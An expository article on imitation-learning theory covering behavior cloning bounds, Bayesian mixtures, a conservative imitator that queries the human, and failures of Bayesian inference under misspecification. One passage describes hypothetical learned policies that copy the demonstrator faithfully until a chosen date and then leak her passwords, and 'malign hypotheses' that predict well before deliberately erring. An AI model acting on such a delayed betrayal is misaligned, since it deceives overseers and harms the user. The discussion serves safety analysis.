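# Realizability and misspecification in provable imitation of humans

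## What an imitation guarantee promises and what it assumes

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from a record of what a competent person did in various situations. It isn't given a goal or a reward, and tries only to do what the person did. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) lists ALVINN, a driving system from 1988, among the early examples. The method is far more common today, because training a language model to predict the next word of human text is a special case of it, as Rohatgi, Block and colleagues point out in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025).

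Copying a human is appealing for safety because most people rarely do anything catastrophic, so a faithful enough copy should rarely do so either. Researchers have proved versions of this claim, but nearly all of their theorems assume realizability, which means that the human's actual behavior matches one of the candidate models the learner considers. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) prove some of the most general results of this kind. They concede that the assumption is often infeasible, since a computational model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person.

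### An assistant that answers the mail

Suppose Vera wants software to answer her mail. Vera is the demonstrator and the software is the imitator. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible reply, given the thread so far. It uses probabilities because Vera would not always answer the same message the same way. A trajectory is a complete thread, from first message to last, and the horizon, H, is the number of replies in it. Vera's policy and her correspondents' habits together determine the probability of each trajectory.

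The hypothesis class Π is the set of policies the imitator can represent, for instance every policy that some setting of a neural network's weights can produce. Behavior cloning is the simplest way to pick one of them. The learner takes Vera's old threads and chooses the policy in Π that gives the highest probability to the replies she sent, which in practice means maximizing the sum of log π(reply | thread so far) over those replies.

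Cohen and colleagues describe the purpose of imitation as having events unfold much as they would have if the demonstrator had been acting all along. A useful guarantee therefore compares whole trajectories rather than single replies. One careless promise in a reply changes every later letter and can lead into threads unlike anything in Vera's record. Such unfamiliar threads are the source of compounding error, the growth of mistakes with the horizon.

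Most of the theory also assumes that each trajectory starts afresh, independently of the others. Cohen and colleagues object with an example similar to Vera's, in which a sales representative who deals with clients by email cannot restart a relationship that has gone wrong. Their theorems instead cover a single history that never restarts.

### Measuring how far apart two policies are

Take a single letter, an invitation, with two possible replies. Vera accepts with probability 0.9 and declines with probability 0.1. Imitator A accepts with probability 0.6. Imitator B always accepts. Three measures of distance recur throughout the theory, and *Statistical Windows in Testing for the Initial Distribution* (2018) sets out all of them for the finite case. With P for Vera's probabilities and Q for the imitator's:

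- Total variation is half the sum of |P − Q| over the possible replies. It is also the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event.
- Squared Hellinger distance is the sum of (√P − √Q)². It runs from 0 to 2.
- KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler, is the sum of P · log(P/Q), with natural logarithms here.

| | Imitator A (accepts 60%) | Imitator B (accepts 100%) |
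|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.130 | 0.103 |
| KL divergence from Vera | 0.226 | infinite |

The divergence for B is infinite because Vera sometimes does something to which B gives probability zero. KL divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions, so swapping Vera and A changes it from 0.226 to 0.311.

This matters for behavior cloning because the log loss it minimizes is, up to a constant, the KL divergence from the demonstrator. If A and B were the only policies in the class, a single declined invitation in the record would permanently rule out B. The learner would then choose A, even though B is closer to the demonstrator by both other measures.

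Two standard inequalities relate total variation to the other two measures. Total variation lies between half the squared Hellinger distance and the Hellinger distance, and it is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. For A, these upper bounds are 0.36 and 0.34, and the actual total variation is 0.30.

Theorists often prefer Hellinger distance because it is easy to work with over long sequences. When letters are independent, 1 − ½(squared Hellinger) multiplies from one letter to the next. For A it is 0.935 on one invitation and 0.935¹⁰, or about 0.51, on ten. The squared distance over ten invitations is then 0.98, so the total variation is at least 0.49, and A is easy to tell from Vera after ten letters even though it looks tolerable on one.

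### From distance to score

Vera has never written down what she wants from her correspondence, so a useful guarantee has to hold for any reasonable way of scoring it. Let a score assign each complete thread a number between 0 and 1. The difference between Vera's average score and the imitator's is the sum, over all threads, of the score times (P − Q). This sum is largest when every thread that Vera is more likely to produce than the imitator is scores 1 and every other thread scores 0. The maximum difference is therefore the sum of P − Q over the threads where P is larger, which is the total variation distance. If scores run from 0 to R, the maximum is R times as large.

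Rohatgi and colleagues state this as an equality. When the current state contains the whole history, as a mail thread does, the largest gap over all bounded scores equals the total variation distance between the two trajectory distributions. In that sense, learning to imitate is the same problem as learning a probability distribution over trajectories. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) makes the corresponding point about Hellinger distance for worst-case guarantees.

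The bound also covers harm. If a thread scores 1 when it leaks a confidential file and 0 otherwise, the imitator's chance of a leak is at most Vera's chance plus the total variation distance. Because the distance is added, the bound is weak where the stakes are high. If Vera leaks a file in one thread in a million and the distance is 0.01, the bound still permits a leak in about one thread in a hundred. Cohen and colleagues prove a separate theorem for very unlikely events, using a conservative Bayesian imitator that hands the decision back to the demonstrator when its leading hypotheses disagree.

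### Where the error comes from

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give a guarantee that shows the usual form of these results. Suppose Vera's policy is one of the |Π| policies in a finite class, and the learner sees n independent threads. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, behavior cloning finds a policy whose trajectory distribution satisfies

squared Hellinger distance from Vera ≤ 2 · log(|Π|/δ) / n.

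With a million candidate policies, 10,000 threads and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.0034. The Hellinger distance and the total variation are then both at most 0.058, so no score between 0 and 1 falls by more than about 0.06. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, the same accuracy takes roughly 41 times as many threads. That increase is surprisingly small for so many more candidates, which is a good part of why theorists are comfortable assuming that the class is big enough.

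A real imitator can fall short of Vera for reasons this formula leaves out. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) divides the shortfall into three parts. Statistical error comes from the limited number of demonstrations. Optimization error arises when the class contains a better policy but training fails to find it. Misspecification error is the rest, and it arises because Vera's policy is not in the class.

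More threads shrink the statistical error and, in the limit, remove it. They don't help when the search gets stuck, which takes a better algorithm or more computation to fix. None of these reduces misspecification, because it depends only on Vera and the class. The only fix is to change the class, for example by giving the software a new kind of input.

Rohatgi and colleagues put the statistical and misspecification parts into one inequality:

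squared distance of the learned policy ≤ C_apx × squared distance of the best policy in Π + statistical error(n).

The last term goes to zero as n grows. No learner that has to choose from Π can achieve a smaller distance than the best policy in Π. The approximation factor C_apx, which is at least 1, measures how many times larger than that minimum the learner's distance may be, even with unlimited data. In the two-policy example, behavior cloning chooses A, at distance 0.130, over B, at distance 0.103, which is a factor of about 1.3. The factor can be far larger on longer sequences.

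### Realizability, and how humans break it

Formally, realizability means that π* ∈ Π, where π* is the demonstrator's policy and Π is the set of policies the learner considers. A Bayesian learner assigns prior probability to its hypotheses before it sees any data, so the requirement is that the true policy has a prior weight w greater than zero. Cohen and colleagues describe this as "the imitator can conceive of the demonstrator."

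The condition requires an exact match, so a class whose closest policy matches Vera on every letter except those from her brother is misspecified, though perhaps only slightly. Some papers assume only approximate membership, and *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) describes an assumption of that sort as weak and quite common. It acknowledges that without the assumption its algorithms would still run, but its guarantees would no longer apply.

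Sometimes the class is too small. Vera may spend an afternoon working out how two clauses of a contract interact, while a small network has a small, fixed amount of computation for each word. Rohatgi and colleagues mention limited models of internet text and weak student models trained to copy strong teachers. In robotics the limit can be physical, since a humanoid robot cannot reproduce every human movement. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) starts from the observation that experts often use richer representations than the learner. It measures the mismatch by the probability that the best policy in the class departs from the expert at any point in an episode, in whichever of the training and deployment environments is worse. This measure suits a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, but a distance between distributions makes more sense for someone as variable as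 Vera.

A bigger network does not help when Vera acts on information the software never gets. Suppose she keeps a paper diary, accepts every invitation when she is free, declines when she is busy, and is free half the time. Software that sees only the letters can do no better on a first invitation than accept at random half the time. Its distance from Vera is zero when measured on letters and replies alone, but 0.5 when the diary is included, and half of its acceptances fall on days when she is busy. So a guarantee about what the imitator can see does not cover a score that depends on what it can't see. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues give the example of human drivers who understand hand gestures at intersections that an autonomous car may not recognize.

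Earlier messages may reveal part of the diary. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) separates hidden variables that the expert can observe from confounding noise that the expert cannot, and includes the special case where the history already contains all of the expert's private information. When the history contains less than that, it can mislead an imitator. In an example from *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), wind affects both a compass reading and the way an expert turns, so the two correlate in the training data. An imitator that cannot observe the wind may learn to steer by the compass reading, even though the reading has no causal effect on the expert's turns.

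People also change. Suppose Vera accepts 90% of invitations until March, then takes a new job and accepts 10%. If every policy in the class ignores the date, the best fit to equal amounts of mail from both periods accepts half the time, which is 0.4 away from Vera in total variation both before and after March. The policies Cohen and colleagues consider may depend on the entire history, so a change that can be predicted from the history does not break realizability for them. Changes are harder to handle when they come from something the mail never mentions, such as a promotion, when they begin after the recordings stop, or when the assistant causes them, as when Vera starts writing more curtly because its drafts are curt.

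### Narrow classes and broad ones

The natural response is to use a larger class, which can in principle be very large. Cohen and colleagues give the example of all programs that compute a policy, with prior weight proportional to 2 to the power of minus the program's length in bits. This class includes Vera's policy if any program can reproduce it.

Her prior weight, though, is tiny. Suppose the shortest program that answers mail exactly as she does is 1,000 bits long, which is surely a large underestimate. Its weight w is then about 10⁻³⁰¹. How much this matters depends on the learner. Cohen and colleagues note that error bounds for full Bayesian prediction, which averages over all the hypotheses, tend to grow with log(1/w), here about 690, while bounds for prediction from the single most probable hypothesis tend to grow with 1/w, here 10³⁰¹. The bounds for their own imitator behave more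 like the latter.

A class that broad also contains many policies nobody wants. For every future date, there is a program that answers exactly as Vera would until that date and then starts forwarding her passwords. These all fit the existing record as well as the true program does, so no amount of past mail can distinguish them, and only the prior favours the true one. Restricting the class to a small, well-understood set could remove them, but it might also remove the program that matches Vera. Researchers disagree about how much the prior helps. Some argue that malign hypotheses, which predict well up to a chosen moment and then err to bring about some outcome, could have shorter programs than the truth.

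## Theorems that assume the human is in the class

Realizability is a strong assumption that allows strong conclusions. If Vera's policy is among the hypotheses, a learner that starts with almost no information about her makes only a limited total error over an unlimited future. Under the same assumption, a cautious imitator will almost certainly never do anything she would never do, and behavior cloning can learn long threads from about as many examples as short ones. Each proof uses the assumption at an identifiable line, so it is easy to see what is lost without it.

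### The Bayesian mixture

The oldest of these results is about prediction only. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) credits it to Ray Solomonoff, who founded the theory of universal prediction. A general version appears in the work of Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*. The learner has a list of hypotheses about how Vera writes, each with a positive prior weight, and the weights sum to 1. It predicts with the mixture ξ, which is the weighted average of the hypotheses:

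ξ(sequence) = sum over all hypotheses ν of w(ν) · ν(sequence).

Write μ for Vera's true policy and w for its prior weight. The proof has four steps.

1. One of the terms in the sum is w · μ(sequence), and no term is negative. So ξ(sequence) ≥ w · μ(sequence) for every possible sequence of replies, a property known as dominance.
2. The ratio μ/ξ is therefore at most 1/w, and its logarithm is at most ln(1/w), however long the sequence.
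3. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its replies, each given what came before. The log ratio for the whole sequence is therefore the sum of the log ratios for the single replies. (The letters Vera receives contribute the same factor to μ and to ξ, which cancels.)
4. Now average over the sequences Vera might produce. The average log ratio for one reply is the KL divergence from Vera to the mixture at that point. Added up over all replies, the expected divergences come to at most ln(1/w).

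Realizability enters at step 1. If Vera's policy is not on the list, the sum has no term of that form.

The number of replies does not appear in the bound. If w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the total error over all time is at most 100 · ln 2, or about 69.3 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). Halving the prior weight adds about 0.69 nats to the bound. Hutter also shows that the squared differences between the two sets of probabilities add up to no more than the KL total. So the expected number of letters on which the mixture's probability for some reply is off by more than 0.1 is at most 69.3/0.01, or about 6,900.

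If w = 0, step 1 shows only that ξ is at least zero, and ln(1/w) is infinite. The argument then puts no limit on how badly the mixture might predict, though it doesn't prove that the mixture predicts badly. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) likewise states that the mixture does well as long as the prior on the truth is not zero. Hutter does not regard this as a serious constraint if the class is large enough, because he holds that every valid physical theory is computable to arbitrary precision. If so, the class of all computable distributions would leave nothing out. But no computer can average over all of them, so anyone who builds such a learner has to use a smaller class.

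A case with two hypotheses shows how the mixture learns. Suppose Vera accepts either 90% of invitations, which is the truth, or 60%, and each hypothesis starts with weight ½. The mixture first predicts acceptance with probability 0.75. If she accepts, the weight on the truth rises to 0.6 and the next prediction rises to 0.78. If she declines, the weight on the truth falls to 0.2 and the next prediction falls to 0.66, further from the true 0.9. The bound, here ln 2 or 0.69 nats, applies to an average over lucky and unlucky records. As *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* notes, an unlikely record can leave the mixture much further from the truth than expected.

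Letting the mixture write the letters is riskier than letting it predict them, because dominance gives only a lower bound on the mixture's probabilities and safety requires an upper bound. Suppose Vera would never forward her passwords, but every hypothesis except the true one assigns probability 1 to her doing so. If the true hypothesis has prior weight w, the mixture initially forwards them with probability 1 − w, which is close to 1 when w is small.

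Watching Vera before imitating her helps. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* shows that after any record, the expected error still to come is at most ln(1/w), where w is the posterior weight on Vera's policy. Once w reaches 0.99, this bound is about 0.01 nats for the entire future, so the mixture's distribution over everything that follows is within about 0.07 of Vera's in total variation. But w can take a very long time to reach 0.99, because a policy that differs from Vera's only in rare situations loses weight only when those situations come up.

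### An imitator that asks when its hypotheses disagree

Cohen and colleagues remove the separate observation period. At every step, their imitator either acts or lets the demonstrator choose, and it updates its weights only on the demonstrator's choices.

1. Rank the hypotheses by posterior weight. Keep a hypothesis if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. The hypotheses that remain are the top set. A smaller α keeps more of them.
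2. For each action, find the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set gives it. The imitator takes the action with that probability.
3. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, θ, the imitator queries the demonstrator.

Suppose four hypotheses about Vera have weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02, and α is 0.1. The second stays because 0.3 is more than a tenth of 0.9. The third and fourth drop out because 0.08 is less than a tenth of 0.98 and 0.02 is less than a tenth of 1. If the first hypothesis has Vera accepting an invitation with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.6, the lowest probabilities are 0.6 for accepting and 0.1 for declining. The imitator accepts on its own 60% of the time, declines on its own 10%, and asks Vera the other 30%.

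If the first hypothesis is true, Vera declines 10% of the invitations that reach her, and 13% of all invitations end in a refusal. That is 1 + θ = 1.3 times her own rate. No action's probability can exceed Vera's by a larger factor while the truth is in the top set, because the lowest probability in the set is then at most her own probability p, and queries add θ · p, for a total of at most (1 + θ) · p. The mixture had no such limit, but this one depends directly on realizability, since the minimum over a set of wrong hypotheses can easily be higher than the true probability.

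The true policy therefore has to stay in the top set, and a theorem shows that, with probability at least 1 − α/w, Vera's policy never leaves it. The proof tracks the reciprocal of the true policy's posterior weight. In the two-hypothesis example, this starts at 2. It falls to 1.67 if Vera accepts, which has probability 0.9, and rises to 5 if she declines, which has probability 0.1. The average is 0.9 × 1.67 + 0.1 × 5 = 2, the same as the starting value. Because the reciprocal is positive and does not rise on average, its chance of ever reaching 1/α from a starting value of 1/w is at most α/w.

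The average stays constant because Vera's probabilities appear both in how often each reply occurs and in how that reply changes the weight of her policy, and they cancel. They cancel only if the learner is tracking the policy that produces the replies. If w = 0, there is no such policy to track, and the starting value 1/w is infinite.

An imitator that always asked would match Vera perfectly and be useless, so Cohen and colleagues also need to show that the queries taper off. They prove that the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

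|A| · (24/w + 12) / α³,

where |A| is the number of available actions. The imitator may go on asking forever, but less and less often. This proof uses a form of dominance too, with the few highest-ranked hypotheses in place of the full mixture. The cube is there because the imitator learns only when it asks. The disagreement among the top hypotheses has a finite total when squared, but that total counts only the steps with a query, which brings in another factor of θ.

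The result that matters most for safety concerns rare events. Let B be some bad event within the first t steps, and let p be its probability if Vera handled everything herself. The theorem requires fairness, meaning that neither Vera nor her correspondents react to whether she or the imitator chose an action. Write s for the query bound above and z for the cube root of t²s/(27p). Then the probability that B happens while the truth is always in the top set is at most

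t² · s / [27 · (log z − log log(1 + z))³].

This bound goes to zero as p does. To cover every case, we must add the probability that the truth drops out of the top set, which is at most α/w. If Vera would never do something, the term with the factor 1 + θ is zero, so the total bound on the risk is α/w. In the password example, the mixture's initial risk could be as high as 1 − w.

For events that are merely rare, the bound is extremely loose. Even with generous values (two possible actions, w = 0.1, α = 0.01 and only 100 steps), it falls below 1 only when Vera's own probability is under about 10⁻⁷⁴⁰⁰. The step-by-step argument gives a tighter bound over 100 steps, because each factor 1 + θ is at most 2 and the total increase is therefore at most 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. With the other values unchanged, the theorem's bound becomes the tighter one only after about 1.5 billion steps. Neither bound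 is useful for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. The theorem shows that sufficiently unlikely events stay unlikely, but it can't be used to certify a particular assistant.

In a small simulation, the imitator did far better than its bounds guarantee. The demonstrator works for a travel agency with three fussy clients. When a client wants a restaurant, the demonstrator specifies four yes-or-no features, such as whether it has a Michelin star. She says yes to each with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client and the feature, so there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible demonstrators. A client quits if the recommendations so far are over 100 times more likely under some other set of tastes than under the client's own.

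With α set to 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator averaged about 487 queries per run of 32,768 steps (1.5% of steps) over 20 runs, and no client quit. On most steps, though, no client wants anything and all the hypotheses agree on doing nothing. The imitator was still cautious at step 1,000 of one run, when hypotheses in the top set assigned one recommendation a probability between 0.11 and 0.44 and the imitator used the lowest value, 0.11.

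If every hypothesis starts with equal weight, the probability that the truth ever leaves the top set in this simulation is at most about 5 × 10⁻⁹. But the query theorem allows the sum of θ³ to reach about 2 × 10⁵⁰, while the actual sum was probably at most a few hundred, judging by the number of queries. The simulation includes the true demonstrator among its 531,441 hypotheses, so it tests how efficiently the imitator queries the demonstrator, but not what happens when realizability fails.

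Because α has to be smaller than w, the query bound grows roughly as the fourth power of 1/w, and Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better rate is possible. They suggest starting with a run of demonstrations, which can quickly raise the weight of the true hypothesis if many hypotheses make clearly different predictions. This does little if nearly all the hypotheses agree at each step, with one departing from the truth at the first step, another at the second, and so on, because the learner can then rule out only one at a time.

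They say the main weaknesses are that the class must contain the truth and that α needs a good value. The second depends on the first, since α should be a few orders of magnitude below w, and nobody knows w. They do not address approximate realizability, where some hypothesis is only close to the demonstrator. They find it plausible, but do not prove, that if the best approximation in the class rarely causes some bad event, the imitator will rarely cause it either.

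### Behavior cloning on long sequences

Behavior cloning uses no prior weights and does not query the human. The bound that Foster and colleagues prove for it, 2 · log(|Π|/δ)/n as given earlier, applies to entire threads. Surprisingly, the bound does not contain the horizon H, even though one bad reply easily leads to another.

The proof starts with a single wrong policy, whose distribution over threads is at squared distance d from Vera's. By chance, this policy might give n independent threads at least as high a probability as her true policy does. The proof bounds the chance of this using the square root of the ratio of the wrong policy's probability to the true policy's. Averaged over Vera's threads, this square root is 1 − d/2 for one thread and (1 − d/2)ⁿ for n independent threads. A nonnegative quantity reaches 1 with probability at most its average, so the wrong policy fits the n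 threads at least as well as the true one with probability at most (1 − d/2)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−nd/2). Imitator A is at squared distance 0.130 from Vera on a single invitation, so it has a chance of at most about 0.001 of fitting 100 independent invitations at least as well as her true policy.

If d is greater than 2 · log(|Π|/δ)/n, the chance that a given policy that far from Vera's fits the data as well as hers is below δ/|Π|. There are at most |Π| such policies, so the chance that any of them fits as well as hers is below δ. Behavior cloning chooses the best fit in Π. Because Vera's policy is in Π, the chosen policy fits at least as well as hers, so with probability at least 1 − δ it is not one of the distant ones.

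The last step relies on realizability. If Π did not contain Vera's policy, behavior cloning would still return the best fit in Π, but that policy could fit worse than hers, and the argument would no longer show that it is close to hers.

The horizon drops out because the proof treats each thread as one observation with one probability, however many replies it contains. The horizon can still matter if the size of the class grows with it. A neural network that uses the same weights for every reply has the same log |Π| at any length. If the learner instead chose a separate policy for each position from 1,000 candidates, log |Π| would rise from 6.9 for one reply to 345 for a thread of 50, and the number of threads needed would rise nearly in proportion. Foster and colleagues observe that nearly all practical work on imitation shares parameters across steps.

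Earlier theory gave a weaker guarantee. In the analysis that Foster and colleagues trace to Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell in 2010, the learner measures its average error on single steps, and the loss in total score can be as large as R · H times that error, where R is the largest possible score. If a thread can earn up to 1 point per reply, then R = H and the loss can grow with the square of the horizon H. Foster and colleagues show that if the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, the loss is at most 4R times the squared Hellinger distance, so in this example it grows at most linearly with H. For scores between 0 and 1, a squared distance of 0.0034 limits the loss to about 0.014.

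Vera varies her replies, which weakens the guarantee. With a variable demonstrator, the loss generally shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of threads, and the limit stays at about 0.06, as before. When every reply can earn a point, the number of threads the learner needs may again grow as H². Foster and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this in the worst case.

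Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. They trained imitators of a simulated walking robot and of a program that plays the Atari game BeamRider, and varied the length of the episodes. With scores normalized for length, the robot imitator's shortfall did not depend on episode length, and the Atari imitator's shrank slightly as episodes got longer. In simplified tests on text generation, performance was also largely independent of length, but the pattern was less clear. The experts for the robot and the game were policies trained by reinforcement learning, not people.

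Assuming realizability removes much of the theoretical reason to ask the human questions. Foster and colleagues construct problems with only two candidate policies in which no method can achieve a loss below a constant times H/n, even if it queries the expert in every situation it reaches. Behavior cloning achieves that rate when the expert is deterministic and the class shares parameters across steps. Questions can still help with some classes, such as those with a separate policy for each step. Practitioners have nonetheless often found that asking helps, and Foster and colleagues list misspecification among the practical considerations their comparison may not account for.

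## Theorems on Bayesian learners when the truth is outside the class

A learner can still apply Bayes' rule when every hypothesis is wrong. The weights still add up to 1 and shift toward the hypotheses that have predicted best, and the calculation doesn't show that Vera's own policy is missing from the list. Some of the guarantees still hold in a weaker form, but others fail no matter how much data the learner gets.

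### The bound that remains

Without Vera's policy on the list, the dominance argument can't start. The mixture still has a term for every policy that is on the list, though, and any of them can stand in for hers. Take a hypothesis ν with prior weight w(ν), and write ξ for the mixture and μ for Vera's policy, as before. Since no term is negative, ξ(sequence) ≥ w(ν) · ν(sequence). It follows that, for every sequence,

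ln(μ/ξ) ≤ ln(1/w(ν)) + ln(μ/ν).

Now average over the sequences Vera might produce. The left side becomes the mixture's total KL error over the first n replies, and the last term becomes the KL divergence from Vera to ν over the same replies:

total KL error ≤ ln(1/w(ν)) + KL divergence from μ to ν.

This bound requires no assumption about Vera. If ν is her policy, the last term is zero and the bound reduces to the earlier one. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, trace a result of this kind to the statistician Andrew Barron and stress that it holds even if the model is completely wrong.

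The last term normally grows with the number of replies. Suppose the best hypothesis, ν, has prior weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and differs from Vera by 0.001 nats per reply. Over a million replies, the mismatch adds 1,000 nats to the 69 that come from the prior weight. The average is still only about 0.00107 nats per reply, so the mixture predicts nearly as well as ν does. But under realizability, the error still to come shrinks toward zero as the learner watches Vera. Here, even after nearly all the weight is on ν, the learner accumulates another 1,000 nats of error every million replies. After 2,000 of those replies, the KL divergence reaches 2 nats and the usual upper bound on total variation reaches 1. Total variation can never exceed 1, so the bound is then uninformative.

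A mismatch of 0.001 nats per reply can also come from very different errors, and the bound is the same for each. Vera might accept 90% of invitations while ν predicts 88.6%, which hardly matters. Or ν might be perfect except on one letter in 6,900, where Vera follows a strict rule and ν gives her reply a probability of only 0.001. That rule would come up about 145 times in a million letters.

The inequality holds for every ν at once, so the best choice of ν can depend on the horizon. Suppose a longer program has prior weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ but a mismatch of only 0.0001 nats per reply. Its low prior weight adds a penalty of 693 nats, so the simpler hypothesis gives the better bound for short records. After about 693,000 replies, the longer program gives the better bound. This is a good argument for broad classes, since a rich supply of hypotheses keeps reducing the rate at which error accumulates,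 even if none of them is exactly right.

The original guarantee holds almost unchanged if, for some constant c, no sequence is more than c times as probable under Vera's policy μ as under ν. Then μ ≤ c · ν, so ξ ≥ (w(ν)/c) · μ. The mixture therefore dominates Vera's policy, with w(ν)/c in place of her prior weight, and the total error over all time is at most ln(c/w(ν)).

For example, suppose the closest hypothesis has Vera accepting 60% of her first ten invitations, when she really accepts 90%, and matches her exactly from then on. The ratio on each of the ten is at most 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so c is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the mismatch adds about 4 nats in total. If the hypothesis stayed at 60%, c would grow by half with every invitation, so no fixed value would work. The same is true of any constant error, however small.

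### Where the posterior goes

Suppose only two hypotheses are left: imitator A from the invitation example, which accepts 60% of the time, and a version of imitator B that accepts 99.99% of the time instead of always. Vera accepts 90% of the time. Each acceptance favors B by a factor of about 1.67, and each refusal favors A by a factor of 4,000. With nine acceptances for every refusal, the log odds of A over B rise by an average of 0.37 nats per invitation, which is the difference between the two KL divergences from Vera (0.596 for B and 0.226 for A). After 100 typical invitations, the odds of A over B have grown by a factor of about 10¹⁶.

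The same averaging works for larger classes, so the posterior tends to settle on the hypothesis closest to the truth in KL divergence. Berk studied this in 1966, and *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proved a version for very large classes. The theorem mainly requires that the prior put enough weight on hypotheses near the closest one, and that the class not be too complex, as measured by how many convex sets of distributions it takes to cover the alternatives.

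The theorem also assumes that observations are independent and come from one fixed distribution. This assumption suits separate mail threads better than one continuous correspondence. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give simpler proofs and a preliminary extension to observations that are independent but not identically distributed. They also show by example that positive prior weight near the closest hypothesis is not enough to guarantee concentration.

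Even when the posterior concentrates as intended, it may concentrate on a poor model. Although B is closer to Vera in total variation, the learner ends up with A, as behavior cloning does, because KL divergence heavily penalizes assigning low probability to something that happens occasionally. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, notes that removing one outlying observation or slightly changing the probabilities of extreme events can therefore lead to very different conclusions.

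The posterior can also become confident when it should not. Grünwald and van Ommen consider a learner with only two hypotheses about a fair coin, that it lands heads 20% of the time or 80% of the time. Both are equally wrong, so a sensible learner would stay undecided. But each head multiplies the odds on 80% by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. After 100 tosses, the odds have more than a one in three chance of being at least a million to one in favor of one hypothesis. This is a serious defect in an imitator that uses its uncertainty to decide when to ask for help.

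### When the closest hypothesis never wins

The posterior can also fail to converge to the closest hypothesis, no matter how much data arrives. Grünwald and Langford proved this with an artificial example in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*.

The task is to predict a yes-or-no label. One good classifier is wrong 20% of the time. Each classifier in an infinite list of bad ones gets the easy examples right and guesses at random on the hard ones, so if 70% of examples are hard, it is wrong 35% of the time.

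1. After m examples, a given bad classifier has a perfect record with probability about 2^(−0.7m). Somewhere among the first 2^(0.7m) or so of them, there is probably one that has guessed right every time.
2. If the prior falls off slowly along the list, that lucky classifier starts with a penalty of about 0.7m bits.
3. The good classifier has a negligible prior penalty, but its 20% error rate costs it about 0.722 bits per example, or 0.722m in total.
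4. Since 0.7 is less than 0.722, the lucky classifier ends up with far more posterior weight, by a margin that grows with m.

That classifier soon makes mistakes on further examples, but the list is infinite, and another classifier with a perfect record takes its place. The learner's error rate stays at about 35% forever, even though 20% was achievable. Giving the good classifier a prior weight of 99% doesn't help, because a fixed advantage cannot make up for a deficit that grows with m.

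Misspecification arises when the learner turns classifiers into probability distributions. The standard method assumes that a classifier is equally likely to err on every example, which is false here. If the resulting distribution for the good classifier were exactly true, an older theorem would guarantee that the posterior converges to it.

Grünwald and Langford show that the Bayesian learner's long-run average error is at most the binary entropy, in bits, of the best classifier's error rate. If the best classifier is wrong 1% of the time, this construction can raise the learner's error to about 4%, and no construction can keep its long-run average above about 8.1%. They also identify two kinds of class for which the problem does not arise. The first is a class simple enough that its classifiers' error rates on the data converge uniformly to their true values, such as a finite class. The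 second is a convex class, which contains every blend of the distributions in it. In classification, however, the blend with the lowest KL divergence may make more errors than the best single classifier.

Grünwald and van Ommen found similar behavior in ordinary linear regression, a far more familiar setting. In their main experiment, the learner could use up to 50 input variables to predict a number, but only four of them mattered. The class contained the correct formula, and its only error was that every model in it had the same amount of noise everywhere. In the actual data, about half the points were exactly zero in every variable, with no noise, and the others were noisier than average.

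Although these easy points lie exactly on the correct line, standard Bayesian averaging preferred models with far too many variables. Its squared error was about three times the best achievable until it had seen around 100 points, after which it recovered. Recovery took longer with 100 candidate variables. When the noise assumption was correct, adding variables made no difference. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that with infinitely many variables the learner would never recover, but they have not proved it. They call their example "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave this way.

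These results are consistent with the mixture bound, since the learner's log loss was excellent throughout and, for a while, even better than that of the best single hypothesis. The mixture blended many wrong formulas into a distribution unlike any of them. This distribution was very narrow at the easy points, which greatly improved log loss there, by more than its off-center predictions worsened it elsewhere. Squared error got worse because it depends only on the center of the distribution.

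A bound on log loss therefore does not guarantee good performance by other measures when the truth is outside the class. The bound is even less useful for the conservative imitator of Cohen and colleagues, which takes the lowest probability among individual hypotheses and so never benefits from blending them.

### Learning more slowly

A common repair is to make the learner trust the data less. The tempered posterior raises each hypothesis's likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1 before normalizing:

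weight of ν after the data ∝ w(ν) · ν(data)^η.

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the prior never changes. In the fair-coin example, each head multiplies the odds by 4^η instead of 4. With η = 0.1, ten more heads than tails gives odds of 4 to 1 instead of about a million to 1.

The right value of η depends on the unknown truth, so Grünwald and van Ommen propose an algorithm, SafeBayes, that chooses η from the data. For each candidate value, it goes through the data in order and adds up the expected log loss of predicting each point with one hypothesis drawn at random from the tempered posterior. It picks the value with the lowest total. Because this loss is not reduced by blending the hypotheses' predictions, a low total means that the posterior weight is on hypotheses that predict well individually. In one version of the regression problem, SafeBayes chose η of about 0.4 and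 nearly eliminated the excess error. In the main experiments, it needed about twice as many points as with a correct model, which is reasonable when half the points carry almost no information.

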